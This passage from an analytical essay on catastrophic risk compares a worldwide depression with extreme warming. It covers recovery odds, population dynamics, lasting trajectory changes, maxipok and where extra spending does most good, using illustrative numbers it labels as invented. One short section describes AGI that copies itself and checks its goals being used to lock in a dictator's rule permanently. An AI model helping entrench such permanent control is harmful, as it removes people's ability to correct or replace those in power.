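A collapse at 3°C or 4°C of warming is much more likely than one at 17°C, and it raises a problem that the optimistic arguments don't resolve. Most of the subsistence farmers who already know how to live without industry are in the tropics and subtropics, where warming will damage crops most. The temperate regions that MacAskill expects to suffer less have far fewer of these farmers, and most of their food comes from farmers who depend on tractors, fuel and manufactured fertiliser.

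## Does the chance of recovery decide the comparison?

The chance of recovery can reverse the ranking of economic catastrophe and climate change, but only if most of the danger comes from a collapse that some people survive. A short formula shows when that is so. The chance that a cause leads to permanent loss is

p × [e + c(1 − r)].

Here p is the chance that the event happens within some period, such as a century. If it does happen, e is the chance that it leads to extinction, and c is the chance that it leads to a collapse without extinction. After such a collapse, r is the chance that the survivors recover, meaning that they return to roughly today's technology.

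### An example with invented numbers

These numbers show how the formula works. They are not estimates.

| | Worldwide depression | Extreme warming |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event, p | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction if it happens, e | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of collapse without extinction, c | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of recovery from collapse, r | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of permanent loss | 2 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |

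If the depression happens, the chance of a collapse without recovery is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. Multiplying by the 20% chance of a depression gives 0.02%. If the warming happens, the chance of a collapse without recovery is 5% × 20%, or 1%. Adding the 0.1% chance of extinction and multiplying by the 1% chance of the warming gives 0.011%. The warming is 11 times as likely to cause permanent loss if it happens, but the depression is 20 times as likely to happen, so the depression poses the greater risk.

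Now suppose that survivors of the economic collapse have a 99.9% chance of recovery instead of 90%. Failure is then 100 times less likely, so the risk from the depression falls to 2 in a million, and the warming is 55 times as dangerous as the depression. The phrase "very probably" could describe either chance of recovery.

If the other numbers stay the same, the two risks are equal when the chance of not recovering from the economic collapse is 5.5%. Rodriguez estimates a 90–97% chance of recovery from a severe nuclear winter, which implies a 3–10% chance of not recovering. That range includes values above and below 5.5%.

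People who are unsure about r should average the chances of failure. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 90% or 99.9% should use a 5.05% chance of failure, which puts the risk from the depression at about 1 in 10,000. That is half the original figure and 50 times the optimistic one, so the lower estimate of r affects the result much more than the higher one.

In the example, survivors of the warming are less likely to recover than survivors of the depression because they would have to rebuild on a hotter planet. If both groups had the same chance of recovery, the depression would remain the greater risk unless that chance exceeded 99.3%.

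### When the other inputs matter more

The chance of collapse, c, and the chance of failing to recover, 1 − r, multiply each other, so halving either has the same effect. How wrong each could be matters more. Nobody has seen a depression destroy civilisation, so the invented 1% for c could easily be 1,000 times too high. If c were 1 in 100,000, the depression would carry a risk of only 2 in a million even if recovery were impossible. The ranking would then depend on c, and research on recovery could not change it.

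The chance of extinction, e, sets a minimum risk that recovery cannot reduce. Even if survivors of the warming always recovered, the warming's risk would still be 1 in 100,000. Extinction matters more than unrecovered collapse whenever e is greater than c(1 − r). In the example, e is a tenth of c(1 − r), but if r rose to 99%, e would be twice as large as c(1 − r). The depression has no such minimum only because the example sets its e at zero. If a depression had even a 0.1% chance of leading to extinction, such as through war, its total risk would double to 4 in 10,000.

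The result is proportional to p, the chance of the event, but an estimate of 20% can be at most five times too low. For warming, p depends heavily on what counts as the event. Hausfather's model runs gave about a 25% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 on current policies, compared with 1% in the example. But 4°C would be less likely to cause a collapse than more extreme warming, so anyone who uses the higher p should also lower c and e.

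### Losing people for good without losing technology

The formula treats recovery as all or nothing. Population models allow for something in between, in which people keep their technology but their numbers never return to the path they would have followed. Alexandrie and Eden measure this with a long-term value ratio:

(share of all present and future lives lost) / (share of present lives lost).

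For extinction, the ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of present lives lost is 1, because both shares are 100%. If a pandemic killed 10% of people and the population later recovered, the world might lose only a tiny share of all future lives, so the ratio would be close to zero. If the population stayed 10% smaller forever, the ratio would be 1, the same as for extinction.

Extinction would still be worse than the pandemic. The ratio measures the value of spending a little more on prevention, assuming that governments care only about people alive now and have divided their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of them. Extinction kills ten times as many people as the pandemic, so the last dollar spent on preventing the pandemic must reduce the risk by ten times as much as the last dollar spent on preventing extinction. If the population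 never recovers from the pandemic, extinction is also ten times as bad for the future, and the two differences cancel out. Spending more on preventing extinction is better value only if the population at least partly recovers from the pandemic.

Parfit's comparison depends on the same assumption. If his war killed 99% of people and the population stayed 99% smaller forever, then on the total view the war would destroy 99% of the future's value, and extinction would destroy only the remaining 1%. The difference in value between peace and the war would then be much greater than the difference between the war and extinction, the opposite of what he concluded.

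### Three models of family size

Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. In the Malthusian model, survivors have more land each, so they raise more children until the population returns to its old level. Living standards rose in Europe after the Black Death, as this model predicts, although historians disagree about how much of the improvement the deaths caused.

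The second possibility is that social norms determine family size. If couples want two children whether they are rich or poor, a population that falls by half will stay at half its former path until the norms change. The ratio is then 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

The Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, includes two opposing effects. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so parents can afford more children. But each hour spent on childcare also costs them more in lost wages, which is a reason to have fewer. Alexandrie and Eden calibrated the model with standard values and found that the balance depends on the number of deaths:

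- If a catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people, the population partly recovers.
- If it kills more than about 13%, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one.
- The ratio is highest, and above 1, for a catastrophe that kills about 35%.

Taken literally, this would make preventing a 35% catastrophe a better use of money than preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden warn against that conclusion, saying the calibration shows only that such cases could exist. It assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the population would otherwise be stable, and it leaves out the possibility that a smaller population would produce fewer new ideas.

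Recovery also depends on what the catastrophe destroys. In a summary of the work, Alexandrie contrasts a pandemic, which leaves buildings and machines intact, with an event that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. None of the three models predicts a recovery from the second kind of event, because each survivor has the same resources as before. Even the Malthusian model, which gives the most optimistic forecast of recovery from a pandemic, predicts a permanently smaller population if land suffers lasting damage. If farmland limited the population and warming permanently ruined 10% of that land, the population would eventually be 10% smaller.

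A depression kills relatively few people and leaves the land intact, but it could still affect later generations if couples had fewer children. Suppose births fell by 10% for ten years and couples never made up for it. About 140 million children are born each year, so over the decade there would be 140 million fewer births, equal to nearly 2% of today's population. If social norms fixed family size forever, all later generations would be smaller by roughly the same share. On the total view, that would be about as bad as a 2% chance of extinction, which is far higher than the 2 in 10,000 chance that the depression in the earlier example would cause permanent loss.

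### How long can the loss last?

That result is hard to believe, because it requires a small disturbance in family life to affect the population for as long as humanity exists. Alexandrie and Eden's illustration has the same problem. They calculate that it costs about $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets, and another $40,000 to give that person an average share of the world's capital, so that the population rises without reducing the capital available to each person. If the Barro-Becker model holds forever and 10^24 people will live in the future, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives. That is more than 1,000 times as many as an existing estimate for spending on protection against biological threats.

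Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take these figures literally. They mention cloning and the copying of minds into computers as technologies that could make today's models of family size irrelevant.

Even a very weak tendency to recover would remove most of the long-term loss. Suppose a catastrophe halves the population, and the gap then shrinks by half every 1,000 years. The total loss equals about 720 years of normal population, or less than one part in a million of a billion-year future. If the gap never shrinks, the loss is half of the future. The argument for putting extinction first therefore holds even if recovery is slow, as long as something, such as a limit set by land or energy, keeps pushing the population back towards its old path.

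The ratio also depends on the impractical assumption that people can buy protection against catastrophes of one size at a time. Hospitals and disease monitoring help with small outbreaks as well as extinction-level ones. Money spent on either goal therefore partly serves the other, which makes the difference in value between them smaller, whichever is better.

### If people stop replacing themselves

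The population might also shrink without any catastrophe. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay stable, and two thirds of people live in countries with fewer. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculate what would happen if the whole world settled at the American rate of 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the last. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion people have already been born, so four fifths of all human births would be in the past.

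The exact rate makes little difference. At 1.8 children per woman, 23% of all births would still be to come, and at 1.0, 14% would be. Geruso and Spears worry that within a few centuries there could be too few people to maintain a complex economy or survive a disaster that a larger population would withstand, though they don't expect the decline to continue until nobody is left. In the formula, a smaller population could raise both c and e.

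They cite a projection that gives a 90% chance that fertility will stay below the replacement level until 2300, and they point out that no country whose fertility fell that low has since sustained a rate high enough to prevent decline. But this record covers only a few generations. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, criticises a later book by Geruso and Spears for dismissing the possibility that future generations will want different things. The earlier chapter does allow for a reversal, though it says nobody knows how to bring one about.

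Thorstad argues that people overvalue reducing existential risk partly because they neglect population dynamics. If only 30 billion people were still to come, extinction would prevent fewer than four future lives for each person alive today, and the suffering in a depression would matter much more relative to extinction. But if there were even a 10% chance that fertility recovered and humanity had the long future Parfit described, the expected number of future lives would still be about a tenth of the number in that future, enough to make extinction far worse than a delay.

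Today's low fertility is also a weaker guide to recovery from a collapse than to recovery from a pandemic. People in industrial societies have small families partly because they have contraception, long schooling and paid work outside the home. Survivors who returned to subsistence farming would lose much of that, and land would again limit their numbers. The Malthusian model describes modern countries poorly, but it might describe these survivors fairly well. They could multiply until they rebuilt industry, and then have fewer children again. The population could therefore recover enough to restore today's technology without returning to 8 billion.

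### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for civilisation, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses some every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period it gets back part of the original stock and starts again.

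In one scenario, "Ouroboros", people start with 800 units of resources and use 1.3 a year, so the first collapse comes after about 615 years. Seventy years later, they have 35% of the original stock again, which lasts another 215 years. They suffer two collapses in 1,000 years. If they recovered only 15% of the stock each time, there would be three collapses, and with 60% there would be one.

Across the scenarios, civilisation was active between 38% and 100% of the time. In seven of the ten, it collapsed in every run. When Blanco and colleagues varied the inputs for those seven, the depletion rate and the "recovery fraction" generally had the greatest effect. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", where the disaster rate mattered most. In that scenario, a high-technology society starts with a large stock of resources but faces a 0.5% chance of disaster each year.

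"Recovery fraction" here means the share of the original resources that people get back after a collapse. It differs from r, the chance that they recover at all. The simulation can't estimate r because its rules make every collapse end after a delay.

The inputs are also assumptions. Blanco and colleagues chose them to fit a story about each future, and say that the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Two scenarios never collapse because they have no resource depletion and no disasters. They gave the fastest depletion rate to "Living with the Land", which they describe as a low-impact society. A different modeller might have given it one of the slowest.

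The simulation's rules also help explain why resources matter so much in its results. A civilisation counts as active whenever it has any resources left, regardless of its technology, so the share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results. Better technology also never makes more resources available. In reality, survivors who still knew how to farm and work metal could make much better use of the same land and ore. The simulation shows how steady depletion could lead to repeated collapses, but it gives little evidence about whether depletion is a greater danger than war or warming.

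### When one recovery is not enough

People who recovered from a collapse would still face the dangers of advanced technology, and they could collapse again. Some informal models, written for an online forum, therefore estimate the chance that humanity eventually reaches lasting safety, for example by settling other star systems. They divide history into stages, such as farming, industry and the dangerous period that began with nuclear weapons, and estimate the chances that humanity moves from each stage to the next, falls back to an earlier one or goes extinct.

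A simplified version shows how this works. Let s be the chance of reaching safety from today without a collapse, and k the chance of collapsing first. The remaining possibility is extinction. If people who recover face the same odds again, the chance of eventual safety, S, is

S = s + k × r × S, which gives S = s / (1 − k × r).

Suppose that s is 50%, k is 40% and r is 90%. Humanity's chance of eventual safety is then 78%. Just after a collapse, it is 90% of that, or 70%. The collapse reduces humanity's chance by a tenth, which equals the chance of not recovering, so the original formula still works. The possibility of further collapses lowers humanity's chances with or without the present collapse, but it doesn't make the present collapse any worse relative to extinction.

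That changes if each new civilisation has worse prospects than the last. Let g be the prospects of a civilisation that has recovered once, as a share of today's. The expected share of the future that a cause destroys is then

p × [e + c(1 − r × g)].

In the earlier example, raising r to 99.9% made the depression far less dangerous than the warming. But if g is 90% for both, the expected loss from the depression returns to about 2 in 10,000, compared with 1.5 in 10,000 from the warming. The depression is again the greater risk, even though the survivors almost always rebuild.

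One reason to expect worse prospects is that people use the most accessible resources first. Much of the phosphorus that farmers now mine for fertiliser, for example, ends up scattered in the sea. If progress became slower, people would spend longer with dangerous technology before they reached safety. One of these models gives the chance of getting through without a collapse as

(1 − h)^(N × f^k),

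where h is the risk of collapse each year, N is the number of years the first civilisation needs, f is how many times longer each new attempt takes than the last, and k is now the number of earlier collapses. With a risk of 0.2% a year and 100 years to go, the first civilisation has an 82% chance. If each attempt takes twice as long as the last, the second civilisation has a 67% chance and the third has 45%.

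Nobody has measured f, and it could be less than 1. Survivors might learn from the books and machines that remained, or be more careful with weapons after seeing what they did. If rebuilding took thousands of years, forests would have regrown and much of the extra carbon dioxide would have left the air. In one model, a fall to pre-industrial technology was 44% as bad as extinction under pessimistic guesses and 17% as bad under optimistic ones. The figures differ because of different opinions about the future, not different evidence.

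In these models, a depression can also do lasting harm without directly causing a collapse, by delaying progress towards safety. Suppose the delay lasts ten years, during which the risk of collapse remains 0.2% a year. That adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. If a collapse destroys 20% of humanity's prospects, a depression would reduce them by 0.4% on average. Since a depression has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is 8 in 10,000, four times the loss from collapses that a depression causes directly. But this calculation assumes that a depression delays safety without also delaying the development of new weapons. If it delays both, the estimate is too pessimistic.

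## What can be lost for good even if civilisation recovers?

If recovery means regaining roughly today's technology, people could recover from a catastrophe and still live under a brutal government that never falls, or on a planet that has lost many of its species. Such losses are trajectory changes, meaning lasting changes in how good the future is that don't come from extinction or collapse. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) used the term more broadly, with existential catastrophe as the extreme case and the loss of a much-loved dolphin species as a far smaller one.

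Trajectory changes are hard to undo and could easily have gone another way. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been different, and Americans have found it hard to change ever since. By contrast, Thomas Edison only sped up progress by inventing the light bulb, because someone else would have invented it later.

### When a lesser disaster leaves a worse future

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) compares catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people with those that kill everyone. Some people who care most about the long-term future focus almost entirely on extinction, because they expect humanity to recover from anything less with its prospects roughly intact. Beckstead calls this "level 2 focus". He shares their concern for the long term but argues for a "dual focus" on both kinds of catastrophe.

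If a lesser catastrophe is 100 times as likely as extinction, the two are equally dangerous when the lesser one destroys 1% of the future's value on average. This could come from a 1% chance of permanent collapse, or a 10% chance of making the whole future 10% worse. Beckstead gives no figures, but he thinks full recovery is much more likely than not. He still thinks lesser catastrophes pose roughly as much total risk as extinction events, except perhaps in the case of AI. For climate change, he considers extreme disruption much more likely than extinction.

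His argument rests largely on our ignorance of why science, democracy and religious tolerance have advanced as never before in the last few centuries. Historians disagree about the causes. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, told him that modern technology depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers. The historian David Christian thought some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were almost inevitable.

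There is little historical evidence about how a severe shock would affect modern progress. The Black Death killed 17–45% of the world's population, but it happened before rapid progress began. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less. Beckstead compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling without knowing how trees grow, who can't be sure it will still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

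This is a good reason to doubt that recovery would be complete, but it doesn't show that the survivors' future would be worse. Beckstead describes several ways a disaster could do lasting harm. A disaster might strike the few regions that produce most new science and stall progress for decades. During the stall, an authoritarian government could take hold and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Society might also regain its technology but not its tolerance and equality.

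A disaster could also have benefits, but Beckstead thinks the harms outweigh them, though he admits he would find this hard to justify formally. One possible benefit is that a disaster could prompt people to prepare for worse ones. Beckstead replies that the 1918 flu made people think about pandemics but not about nuclear weapons. Others suggest that a setback to industry would give people more time to mature before they develop dangerous technology. Beckstead doubts that people could use the time well, since it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives.

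### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows this rule would ignore a trajectory change unless it was bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe or made one more likely.

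MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published in January by the research group Forethought. They say the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy: the future will almost certainly be either very good or nearly worthless, and nothing people do can produce an outcome in between. If that were true, the only way to improve the future would be to make the very good outcomes more likely.

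To test this, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript b marks what happens by default, and x what happens if people take the action. If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

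The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the risk of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

In one example, there is a 1% risk that terrorists will use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a free future is worth 100, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 4, from 99 to 95. Someone who followed maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still support it.

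The answer depends on the numbers. If the risk of extinction were more than 5%, the world government would be the better choice.

### Are futures really all or nothing?

MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually work out what is right and do it. They reply that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, so most decent futures come close to the best possible one. But even with such a limit, more suffering always seems to make things worse, so bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

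The third defence is that the best way to use resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Even if it is true, groups with different values might divide up the resources. If people who wanted the best use controlled 30% of them, the future would have about 30% of its possible value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, pointed out, however, that if resources were divided among a vast number of groups, the average value would be hard for anyone to shift, and survival would again matter most.

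Another commenter objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a few exceptions don't refute it. They also suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most harmful changes that become permanent would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, most such changes would already count as existential catastrophes, and a permanent loss of only 5% would be unusual. Bostrom made a similar reply to Beckstead in 2013, saying that existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes, but he conceded that the concept is less useful if futures vary continuously between good and bad.

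Maxipok also has a practical advantage. A third commenter noted that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

### Do lesser effects fade?

Maxipok might still be a good rule if only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all eventually stop mattering. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that long-term effects decide what is best in fewer cases than many people suppose. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper, two of his reasons are that an action's effects may not last, and that people may be unable to predict the ones that do.

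The world-government example shows how much this matters. Here is the loss if the government makes each year 5% less valuable and humanity would otherwise have a billion equally good years:

| How long the government lasts | Share of the future's value lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 5 in 100 million |
| 1 million years | 5 in 100,000 |
| 200 million years | 1% |
| Forever | 5% |

A tyrannical government would have to last 200 million years before its harm outweighed the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction. A thousand-year tyranny would be terrible for the people who lived under it, but on the total view it would be worth accepting to remove that risk.

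MacAskill and Assadi think some changes could last that long. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike a human ruler, it could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals had not changed. Groups that settle other star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could be permanent.

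A temporary regime might become permanent if it held power at the right moment. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a dictator takes power for ten years and uses the time to secure another 20. AGI arrives during those 20 years, and the dictator uses it to rule forever. They think some form of permanent "lock-in" this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

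Any lock-in might also be imperfect. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that an AGI with fixed goals would keep learning, and that new evidence might change how it interpreted those goals. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. The second objection hardly weakens the argument, since the whole future in the table is a billion years long.

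### The regime that outlasts the depression

A depression could end within a decade, but the government it brought to power could survive. Long slumps can increase support for extremists, as happened in the 1930s. Beckstead describes a permanent authoritarian regime taking hold after a disaster far deadlier than a depression has stalled science. The dictator in MacAskill and Assadi's example, who rules for ten years, could come to power without such a disaster.

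Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 20% chance of a worldwide depression. Suppose also that a depression would have a 1% chance of leading to a regime that makes the future permanently 5% worse. The expected loss is 20% × 1% × 5%, or 1 in 10,000, which is half the loss from an unrecovered economic collapse in that example. But if the regime lasts 1,000 years and humanity lasts a billion, the expected loss is only 1 in 10 billion.

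Past dictatorships are an imperfect guide to which figure is more accurate. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule, but a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. It would also have surveillance methods that did not exist in the 1930s. If MacAskill and Assadi are right about AGI, a depression shortly before its arrival could matter far more than an equally deep one a century earlier.

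Depressions can change societies for better or worse. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, but it also led to the New Deal in the United States. If lasting improvements were as likely and as large as lasting harms, the average effect of depressions on civilisation's long-term trajectory would be zero. The link between depressions and extremism suggests that harms are more likely, but it doesn't show that any of them would last.

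### Species, ice and coastlines

Some damage to nature is both likely and permanent, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between a likely, recoverable economic catastrophe and an unlikely, permanent climate catastrophe. Warming of 2.7°C, close to what current policies would bring by 2100, could put about 5% of species at risk of extinction, and economic recovery would not bring back those that died out.

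Ord provides a way to compare such losses with human extinction. Suppose that losing a species takes a fixed amount of value, d, from every later year. Over T years the loss is d × T. If an average year of humanity's future is worth v, human extinction loses v × T. The first loss is therefore

d / v

as large as the second, however long the future lasts. A delay becomes less important relative to extinction as the future gets longer, but a permanent loss of this kind doesn't.

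The species lost to 2.7°C of warming might reduce the value of every future year by, say, 0.01% of the value of a year today. If the average future year is otherwise as valuable as a year today, that loss would be as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction, which is about the same as the chance of permanent loss from extreme warming in the earlier example. But if people make the average year 100 times as valuable as today, v is 100 times larger and the loss is only as bad as a 1 in a million chance of extinction.

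Ord's comparison also requires the loss to be permanent. He notes that many apparent gains would have happened later anyway, such as a discovery that another scientist would soon have made. That objection doesn't apply to saving something irreplaceable, but most species would eventually die out even without human interference. If a species would have lasted another million years, its early extinction affects only a thousandth of a billion-year future. New species would also evolve, though not the same ones.

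Losing ice sheets and coastlines would harm people mostly by flooding homes, farms and ports. Moving whole cities inland would be enormously expensive, but later generations might live just as well there. The ice could also grow back after the planet cooled, although that would take far longer than any human plan. But flooding would destroy some historic places for good.

### Does nature matter without people?

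People who value nature only for what it does for humans would count the loss of food, medicines, beauty and scientific knowledge. These losses could be large, but people can replace some of what they lose, and those born later may not miss animals they never knew.

If only the well-being of creatures that can feel matters, extinction is bad mainly because of what happens to individual animals. The loss of most plant species would then matter only through its effects on creatures that can feel. Losing wild animals might even be an improvement if their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, as some people believe.

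Others think species and ecosystems are valuable in themselves. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person alive destroying every other living thing. No human would suffer from this, yet many people think it would be wrong. Their reaction suggests that nature matters for its own sake, but it doesn't show how much nature matters compared with humanity.

The weight given to nonhuman life could change the ranking. Suppose the rest of life is worth as much as humanity, and its value is proportional to the number of species. Permanently losing 30% of species would then destroy 15% of all value, which is as bad as a 30% chance of human extinction. A pandemic that killed every person but left nature intact would be only half as bad as a runaway greenhouse effect that killed nearly everything. Someone who values only people would consider the two equally bad.

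Anyone who gives nature this much weight must also count the harm that people do to it. Farming and hunting destroy species even without climate change, so human extinction might look like a gain. Beckstead considers a related worry, that modern civilisation does more harm than good through its effects on the environment, animals and traditional cultures. He thinks its benefits are greater, and that people could correct many of its faults with much less harm than a global catastrophe would cause.

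Other species may also need humans in the long run. In the online discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a commenter who wanted Ord to include animals agreed that humanity is useful to all creatures that can feel. Only people could deflect a large asteroid, for example, or carry other species to a new home before the sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Even someone who cares only about nature has a reason to want humanity to survive, if people get better at protecting nature.

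## Which deserves the next unit of effort?

To decide which catastrophe to work harder to prevent, people need to know how much harm one more dollar or hour of work would avert. The permanent-loss formula measures only the size of a risk. Even a huge risk can be a poor place to spend the next dollar if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if others have already funded everything that works.

The harm that an extra dollar averts is roughly

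size of the risk × share of it that 1% more spending removes × percentage by which the dollar raises spending.

The last factor is large when people spend little on a problem, so neglected problems often offer better value. The result, which economists call marginal cost-effectiveness, can differ greatly from the average value of the money spent so far.

### When the smaller risk wins

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of spending removes a tenth of whatever risk remains:

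| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of permanent loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Current spending per year | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Risk that an extra $100 million a year removes | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The extra money would double B's budget and remove a tenth of B's risk. It would raise A's budget by only 0.1%, about 1/700 of a doubling. Although B is a tenth as dangerous as A, the money would do about 66 times as much good if spent on B.

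A still deserves the larger budget. If all the money were divided from scratch, the best split would give A about $95 billion and B about $5 billion. The next dollar should go to B only because B is so far below its share.

Neglect alone isn't enough reason to choose a problem, either. If doubling the budget removed only 0.1% of B, the extra $100 million would do more good spent on A. Sometimes people spend little on a problem because nobody has a plan that would work.

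### What people already spend

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024. About $1,907 billion went to mitigation (cutting emissions) and $64 billion to adaptation. Another $36 billion served both purposes. The preliminary total for 2025 is $2.06 trillion.

These figures overstate the extra effort because they include the full price of clean products, when people might have bought dirtier ones instead. Households spent $111 billion on battery electric cars in 2024, and many of them would otherwise have bought petrol cars. But even if only 1% of mitigation finance were extra, that would be $19 billion a year.

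A well-funded problem can still be short of money. Abraham and colleagues estimate that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take an average of $7.8 trillion a year until 2030. Adaptation is further behind. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports the UN environment agency's estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. International public funding for it was $28.2–31.7 billion in 2024, and even tripling that would cover at most 29% of the need.

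Nobody publishes a comparable total for preventing financial crises, since much of the cost falls on banks and their customers. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made banks raise more of their funding from shareholders, who take losses before depositors do. They also run regular stress tests to check whether large banks would survive a severe recession. Governments insure deposits, up to €100,000 per person at each bank in the European Union, so people have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. Central banks can lend to sound banks that still run short of cash, and the IMF can lend about $1 trillion to countries in trouble.

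Such measures also have diminishing returns. In 2010, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that raising banks' capital from 7% to 8% of their risk-weighted assets would cut the yearly chance of a banking crisis by about a third and lower output by about 0.1%. Each further point would prevent fewer crises but lower output by a similar amount. None of these measures would stop a depression that began with a war or a failed harvest, and the IMF could do little if every major economy collapsed at once.

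People spend far less on preparing for collapse. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to feed everyone if a nuclear winter or the loss of industry ruined ordinary farming. It describes itself as the only organisation devoted solely to the failure of the global food system. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, co-founder Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 to avoid halving its budget, which suggests a full budget of roughly $1.6 million. The charity had made that cut by November 2025. Governments also hold grain reserves, but these are mostly meant for a bad harvest or a short war and would not last through years of failed harvests.

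Denkenberger thinks that AI safety should receive more total funding than resilience, but that an extra dollar does about as much good in either. This fits the example of A and B, though he was raising money for his own organisation. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, considered his appeal and declined it without giving a specific reason. 80,000 Hours calls resilience promising but knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities.

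### Should longtermists work on climate change?

Longtermists, who put great weight on how the distant future goes, often rank climate change below other dangers. Ord's estimates show why. He puts the existential risk over a century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from climate change, which would make engineered pandemics 30 times as dangerous as climate change. Yet Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. If these estimates are even roughly right, an extra dollar does much more for the long-term future, on average, if spent on preventing pandemics than on climate change.

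Other longtermists reply that this ranking leaves out warming's indirect effects. Governments coping with floods and refugees have less money and attention for preventing pandemics. Countries that blame each other for the damage may refuse to cooperate on controlling biological weapons. Heat and rising seas could also make life worse for a very long time. That should matter even more to anyone who suspects improving lives is more important than adding happy ones.

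The argument about weakened governments is too broad, since it applies to almost anything harmful. Badly priced water and aggressive nationalism also strain governments and raise the risk of conflict. The argument would change the ranking only if climate policy reduced the risk of a pandemic or a war more than the same effort spent directly on those risks, and there is little evidence that it does.

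A better reply is that people fund individual projects, not causes. Suppose the average pandemic project does ten times as much good as the average climate project, but the best climate projects do 50 times as much good as the average one. The best climate projects would then do five times as much good as the average pandemic project, though they might not do more than the best pandemic projects. Research on how warming might lead to war may be one of these climate projects, because so few people have studied it. Another may be cutting emissions from heavy industry, which received only $29 billion of the $2 trillion in climate finance.

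### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all. They consider events that would kill at least 5 billion people and focus on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such an event at about 1.85% per decade.

They propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value it as follows:

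1. The catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. The lives are therefore worth about $1.27 trillion.
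4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With a larger cut in risk, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

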